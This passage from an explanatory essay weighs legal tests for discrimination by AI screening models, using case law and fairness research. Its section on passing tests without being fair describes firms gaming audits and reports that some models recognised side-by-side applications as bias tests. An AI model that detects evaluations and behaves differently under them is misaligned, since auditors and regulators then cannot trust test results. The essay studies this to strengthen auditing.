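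| Rerun presumption: a deployer that did not test, or cannot rerun the decision, must disprove discrimination | Wins if the employer deleted the model | Employer can probably rebut | Wins if the employer kept no record of the random draws |

### The no-flip rule

Under the no-flip rule, a decision is unlawful if changing only the person's race or sex reverses it. The rule's legal basis is *Bostock* and *James*, and two runs of a fixed model are enough to apply it. Suppose a model takes four points off the scores of two applicants, A and B, because of their race or sex. If the deduction changes the decision only for A, then A wins and B loses, even though both lost the same number of points.

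The main weakness of a flip test is that a model can pass it by relying on a proxy for race. The bank that approved 70% of applicants from North and 30% of those from South never changed a decision when a tester changed the applicant's race, yet it approved far fewer Black applicants than white ones.

The rule also fails when a model samples its answers. Two runs of A's application under her own name disagree 48% of the time, so a sampled model would fail a literal no-flip rule even if it were never given a name. A court could instead require the probability of rejection to be the same under both names. But a tester can only estimate those probabilities from a limited number of runs, so the court would have to decide how large a difference is too large to attribute to random variation.

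### The noise rule and "two or three standard deviations"

American courts already have a rough answer to that question for hiring statistics, from *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977, reproduced on FindLaw). The government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black. In the city and county of St. Louis together, 15.4% of teachers were Black, so random hiring from that area would have produced about 62 Black hires.

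The Supreme Court measured the shortfall in standard deviations, which describe how much a count typically differs from its expected value by chance. For n hires, each with probability p of being Black, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). Here that is √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846), or about 7.3, so the shortfall of 47 is more than six standard deviations. The Court wrote that a gap of "more than two or three standard deviations" would undercut the idea that hiring was random with respect to race.

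The district wanted to leave the city out of the comparison, which had a policy of trying to keep half its teaching staff Black. In St. Louis County alone, only 5.7% of teachers were Black. Using that figure, the expected number of Black hires falls to 23, and the shortfall of eight is only about 1.7 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for a decision on which area to use, and added that statistical proof does not require precise calculations of significance. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. One of his law clerks had calculated that chance would produce even the smaller shortfall only about 5% of the time.

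A court could apply the same measure to repeated runs of one application, but only by analogy, because *Hazelwood* concerned a pattern across many hires. Suppose a tester runs A's application 100 times under each of two names and gets 60 rejections under one and 40 under the other. If the name made no difference, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 7.1. The gap of 20 is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations, which exceeds a threshold of two but not three.

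The number of runs matters as much as the threshold. With the same rejection rates, 20 runs per name would give a gap of 1.3 standard deviations and 200 runs would give 4. With 45,000 runs per name, a difference between rejection rates of 50% and 49% would reach 3. In a hiring case against a school district, the sample is limited by the number of teachers hired, but anyone with access to a model can keep running it. A court that adopted the noise rule would therefore also need to set a minimum effect size, such as a change of five percentage points in the chance of rejection.

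A fixed model always gives the same score to the same input, so any difference in score exceeds its noise floor, including B's four points. The uncertainty comes from the choice of names. Suppose the scores for names that suggest the same race have a standard deviation of three points. The difference between two randomly chosen names then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a four-point gap is not unusual. If the tester tries 20 names for each race and the averages still differ by four points, the gap is about 4.2 standard errors. A's single swap proves that she lost the place because of her name, but the tester would need many names to show that race was the reason.

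The noise rule's main weakness is that it shows only that race affects the model's results, not that race decided the claimant's case.

### The causation rule and proportional damages

The causation rule applies the ordinary civil standard, so the claimant must show that the characteristic more likely than not changed her own outcome. This standard suits a fixed model, where the probability that the characteristic changed the outcome is 100% for A and zero for B. For the sampled version of A, repeated runs put that probability between about 33% and 100%, or at 60% if each run is independent.

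When many people are in that position, an all-or-nothing rule can produce total damages that don't match the group's loss. Suppose 100 applicants each face a 60% chance of rejection under their own names and 40% under the other name. The employer rejects 60 of them, but would have rejected about 40 without the effect of their names. If the court uses the lowest estimate of one third, all 60 lose and the employer pays nothing for the 20 lost places. If it accepts 60%, all 60 win and the employer pays for three times as many places as the group lost. Paying each rejected applicant a third of the value of a place would bring the total to the value of 20 places.

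Courts have awarded damages for lost chances. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an actress was one of 50 finalists for 12 theatrical engagements, and the organizer did not give her a proper opportunity to attend the interview. Nobody could say whether she would have won an engagement, but the English Court of Appeal upheld a jury's award of £100 for the lost chance. In *Doll v. Brown* (1996), a US federal appeals court suggested that compensating for lost chances would suit cases about competitive promotions.

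Title VII's same-decision defence rules out damages if there is only a one-in-three chance that A lost the place because of her name. Congress would have to change the statute before a claimant whose chance of having lost out through discrimination is below one half could reliably recover a share of the damages.

The damages may also be too small to support a case. If there is a one-third chance that A lost a place on the shortlist, and one in five shortlisted applicants gets the job, there is a one-in-fifteen chance that A lost the job. For a job worth $45,000 to A, that comes to $3,000, which would not pay for an expert.

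### The similarity rule

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a decision system should treat similar people similarly. A common way to write it is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

where f(x) is a person's score and d(x, x′) is how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. L sets how many points each unit of difference may be worth. If experience is all that matters and L is two points per year, two applicants whose experience differs by one year may differ by at most two points.

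The original version has no L and compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of scores. One of its measures adds up the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome and halves the total. For the sampled version of A, this gives ½(|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6|), or 0.2.

If a name is irrelevant to the job, A and the renamed A are at distance zero, so any difference in treatment is a breach. The four-point differences for A and B are therefore breaches, as is the sampled version's difference of 0.2. The bank that passed every flip test can also breach the rule. Its applicants from North and South had equally strong finances, so if finances are all that matter, their distance is zero and approval rates of 70% and 30% are a breach.

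American and British law already contain something like the distance d. A comparator in the Eleventh Circuit must be "similarly situated in all material respects", and the Equality Act requires "no material difference". Courts use these tests to decide whether two people are alike, but the tests do not measure how much better one may be treated for having one more year of experience. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

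"Fairness Through Awareness" also allows deliberate adjustments to d, the distance that measures how different two people are for the purpose of a decision. Some colleges make a similar adjustment when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. A regulator could likewise count a mother's 12 papers as equal to a man's 18. Parties who disagree about the right comparator would then be disagreeing about how to set d, which the formula does not determine.

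Two other features make the full rule hard for a court to adopt. First, the original version rules out sharp cut-offs. Applicants with scores of 59 and 61 are nearly alike, but a cut-off of 60 always rejects one and shortlists the other. To comply, an employer would have to replace the cut-off with a lottery in which the chance of a place rises gradually with the score. Second, the rule forbids arbitrary differences in the treatment of two white men of the same age, which discrimination law does not. A court could interpret existing law to require equal scores for applications that differ only in a protected characteristic, but the rest of the rule would need legislation.

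### The pathways rule

Under the pathways rule, race or sex may affect a decision only through permitted factors, such as qualifications. *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) presents a procedure for this in which a regulator lists the sensitive variables, such as sex and race. A bank may then ask the regulator to allow other variables, such as salary, that are correlated with the sensitive ones. A system is fair if changing the sensitive variables while holding the allowed variables fixed never changes the decision.

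To add a variable to the allowed list, the bank would have to justify it much as an employer justifies a practice under disparate impact law. This is the rule's legal basis, and its strength depends on how courts interpret "business necessity". The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employment practices are "presumptively job-related" and gives background checks and SAT scores as examples. If courts agreed, an employer could put nearly any variable it wanted on the list.

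A's name is not a qualification, so her flip is a breach. But if years of experience are on the allowed list, the employer may deduct points for her career gap, even though motherhood caused it. Whether B's result is a breach depends on whether the rule covers scores, since Chockler and Halpern's definition covers only the decision. Their definition also requires identical outcomes rather than equal probabilities, so a court would have to adapt it for a model that samples its outputs.

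The regulator must also look for proxies among the variables that are not on the list. Testing each one separately for a correlation with sex is not enough. For example, pet ownership might be equally common among men and women but correlate strongly with salary among men and not at all among women. Pet ownership and salary together would then predict sex better than salary alone.

Chockler and Halpern prove that certifying a system for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method can do it quickly in all cases. Checking one complaint is much easier because the regulator has to try only the combinations of sensitive characteristics for that person, and there are usually few.

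The definition can give strange results. In one of their examples, a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. All the women have low salaries and low impulsivity, while all the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan. If the regulator then adds salary to the allowed list, the system counts as unfair. The test now holds a woman's low salary fixed while changing her sex, which produces an impulsive man with a low salary. The bank would refuse him, although no such man exists in the example.

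*PopResume* measures the pathways through which sex or race affects a model's scores in résumé screening. It uses 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, based on American population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states vary with sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. The paper divides the effect of sex or race into a part that runs through education and experience, a part that runs through name and address, and a remaining direct effect.

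Qualifications and name or address both made a significant difference in 53 of the 120 combinations of occupation, résumé format, characteristic and model tested. Only qualifications mattered in six, and only name or address in another six. In six more, the direct and indirect effects almost cancelled out, so an audit of group averages would have found nothing wrong.

The analysis found direct effects in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé gave no explicit sign of sex or race, and the researchers conclude that the models inferred the characteristic from other details. But nearly everything in the résumés derives from the listed facts, and the analysis merges some categories of those facts to get stable estimates, so some of the effects it counts as direct may have operated through names.

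The pathways rule's main weakness is that someone has to sort the factors, and *PopResume* acknowledges that its own sorting is only one plausible choice. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, suggests replacing the list with a measurement. A characteristic could influence a prediction only to the extent that it actually affects the predicted outcome. Severe visual impairment makes driving more dangerous, so it could count against a driving licence applicant, but by no more than the added risk.

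That proposal would be hard to reconcile with *Manhart*. If sex is one cause of women's longer average lives, Beigang's rule would let an employer consider sex when predicting the cost of a woman's pension, but the Supreme Court did not let employers charge women more for their pensions.

### What strict causal fairness can cost

The strictest version of the pathways rule forbids race from affecting a decision through any pathway, even schooling. This is counterfactual fairness, the standard behind the knock-on change. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that it usually leads to policies that nobody with ordinary goals would choose.

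They imagine a college with limited places. All its decision-makers want students who will graduate, and some of them also want a more diverse class. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could adopt another one that every decision-maker prefers. The theorem holds that almost every possible population of applicants makes any counterfactually fair policy dominated in this way. The same is true of policies that block the influence of race along only some paths. The main conditions are:

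- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each racial group. They differ only in how much they value diversity.
- Some applicants in each group are worth admitting.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, without large clusters at a single value, and this holds jointly for the real applicants and their altered versions.
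- The fairness condition compares people within a finite number of categories, and at least two of these categories occur in every group.

"Almost every" is used here in its technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but a population picked at random from a smooth range of possibilities would have zero probability of being one.

Under a second, more drastic theorem, the decision can depend only on traits that race does not influence. The theorem applies when there are finitely many possible records, the fairness condition compares people with identical records, and changing someone's race could turn their record into any other that shares those traits. In the college example, the applicants differ only in race and test score, and race influences the score, so the college must give everyone the same chance of a place. If the college also knew their ages, and race had no connection with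 age, it could select by age but by nothing else.

The second theorem has an exception when changing race or sex shifts every score by the same fixed amount. The college can then comply by setting cut-offs that differ by that amount. The exception applies to the first expert's equation for A's career gap, because being a woman always adds two years out of work and so lowers her score by four points. An employer could satisfy the rule by shortlisting women at 56 and men at 60. But Title VII expressly forbids different cut-offs by sex on employment tests, so an American employer that complied with the fairness rule would probably break the statute.

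Neither theorem counts against the no-flip rule, because both concern indirect effects, and Nilforoshan and colleagues contrast the definitions they study with simply withholding race from the decision. The theorems also don't give American colleges a lawful alternative, because the efficient policies in the model generally set a separate threshold for each racial group, which the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions largely prohibits.

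### The rerun presumption

Under the rerun presumption, a deployer that never tested its model, or cannot rerun the decision, has to prove that the characteristic did not affect the decision. If A's employer still has the model, the rerun decides her case and the presumption has no effect. If the employer deleted the model, she wins unless the employer can prove this with other evidence.

B would probably still lose. The employer could produce a record that he scored 40 and an audit showing that names moved scores by at most six points, too few to bring him to 60. The rule matters most in the sampled version of A's case, because without a record of the random draws, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

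Chockler and Halpern include a similar check in their complaints procedure. The bank gives the regulator the data it used for the person who complained, and the regulator confirms that the software produces the recorded decision from that data.

In Britain and the EU, the presumption would extend existing law, which already shifts the burden of proof once the facts suggest discrimination. It would be a bigger change in the United States, because under current law the claimant normally has the burden of persuasion and an employer that routinely replaced its model would probably face no penalty.

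The danger is that a firm could be held liable when it has not discriminated. Everyone has a race and a sex, so every rejected applicant could bring a claim against a small firm whose provider had withdrawn the model it rented. A court could reduce this risk by requiring some initial evidence that the model responds to the protected characteristic, such as someone else's audit of the same version.

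### Passing the test without being fair

A company that knows which test it has to pass can prepare for it. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that persuades its regulator to let it use salary as a factor and convert salaries into an internal currency. During the conversion, the bank replaces the last digit of each salary with 0 for men and 1 for women, which lets the model decide entirely by sex. A salary of 87,325, for example, becomes 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman.

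A tester who changed only the field for sex would find no flips, because the model uses the digit instead. To detect this use of the digit, the tester has to start from the original application and repeat every step that turns it into the model's input. For this reason, Chockler and Halpern want the bank to disclose how it computes each input, though they add that spotting the digit would take "an alert regulator".

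A bank could also omit from its test data the applicants who would reveal a proxy. Chockler and Halpern expect the regulator to notice once it can see all the applications or an omitted applicant complains. They are less sure what to do if the bank has better machine learning than the regulator and can find proxies the regulator cannot.

A company may be able to make a biased language model pass a flip test without tampering with anything. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions not to discriminate work with a bare prompt but fail when realistic details are added, so the company could test the model with a bare prompt and then deploy it with those details. It could also test the model by showing it several versions of an application side by side, a format that the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment usually identified as a test of bias.

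Employers could also exploit the noise rule by running each application too few times. With only 20 runs per application, they will rarely find a gap of two standard deviations, even if the name shifts the chance of rejection by 20 points. The rerun presumption could likewise encourage token tests if any test were enough to avoid it. If 3% of a model's decisions flip, a test of 20 applications will find no flips 54% of the time.

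A court could guard against most of this by giving weight only to tests that resemble real use. The tester would draw a random sample of real applications, submit each version separately with the employer's actual instructions and settings, and use names the employer had not seen in advance. The tester would also rerun the unaltered applications and compare the results with the recorded decisions to show whether the tested system was the one in use.

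### Colour-blind doctrine

American courts would also have to fit any rule to the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution. In June 2026 a majority of the justices referred to "our colorblind Constitution". According to Banks and colleagues, this was the first time a majority had used the phrase approvingly. On this reading, the equal-protection guarantee forbids the government to treat people differently by race, whether the aim is to harm a disadvantaged group or to help it.

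The no-flip rule fits this doctrine well. It requires the same result for the same application whatever the applicant's race, and courts can apply it without counting outcomes by group. A white applicant who would have done better with a name that suggests a Black applicant gets the same protection as A. The rule would also stop an algorithm from raising its predictions for students whose teachers had written prejudiced letters about them, as a colour-blind court probably would.

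Choosing a model for its group outcomes is riskier. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. Title VII allows such a step only if the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

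Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer that finds its screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer might retrain the model on reweighted data or switch to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. Either response could count as racial discrimination because the employer acted to change the racial result. Their concern grew after *Callais*, the 2026 voting-rights decision, which they read as allowing race-conscious action only to counter intentional discrimination. They are predicting what courts may do, but they think courts should not read the Constitution this way.

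The Office of Legal Counsel already takes the stricter view that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The National Women's Law Center replies that the office's opinion does not change employers' right to take voluntary measures to improve equal opportunity.

Scholars disagree about what this means for algorithms. Banks and colleagues cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect courts to treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. They also cite Pauline Kim, who argues that correcting a model for racial bias does not classify anyone by race. *Ricci* may apply more narrowly, because the firefighters had studied for months and the city decided not to use the results only after the exam.

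In the lending example, a bank that stopped using district raised the share of Black applicants it approved from 38% to 46%. If the bank dropped district because the retrained model predicted defaults equally well without it, the bank would have a good defense against a discrimination claim by white applicants. The same model would be harder to defend if the bank's emails showed that it dropped district to approve more Black applicants.

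A's employer would face less legal risk if it hid names after a flip test. It would have to consider race to run the test, but it would do so to stop the model from responding to race. No court has confirmed this distinction for an AI system.

### Interpretation or legislation

Courts could adopt three of the rules without new legislation. To adopt the no-flip rule, an American court would have to extend *Bostock* to a model's decisions and hold that using the model satisfies the intent requirement. The causation rule is already the ordinary standard of proof. Courts could adopt the noise rule as a matter of evidence, since *Hazelwood* set no exact threshold and trial judges already decide how much weight statistics deserve. British tribunals could adopt all three rules under the Equality Act without the difficulty over intent, and could add a limited rerun presumption through the existing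 shift in the burden of proof.

The other rules depend on decisions that judges are badly placed to make. A graded measure of similarity or a list of permitted factors needs a body with the power to set it in advance, because an employer cannot design a model to meet a standard that a court will announce years later. A general presumption in American law against deployers that cannot rerun a decision would shift the burden of persuasion, and that change should also be left to Congress or, under their own statutes, the states.

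Legislators would also have to consider the colour-blind doctrine, because a list of factors chosen by a regulator to equalize results between races would invite a challenge. A duty to keep records would avoid that problem because it applies to every applicant alike. If California added the model version, the settings and the random draws to the data that its employers must already keep, a court could often replay the run that rejected an applicant like A instead of estimating a probability.
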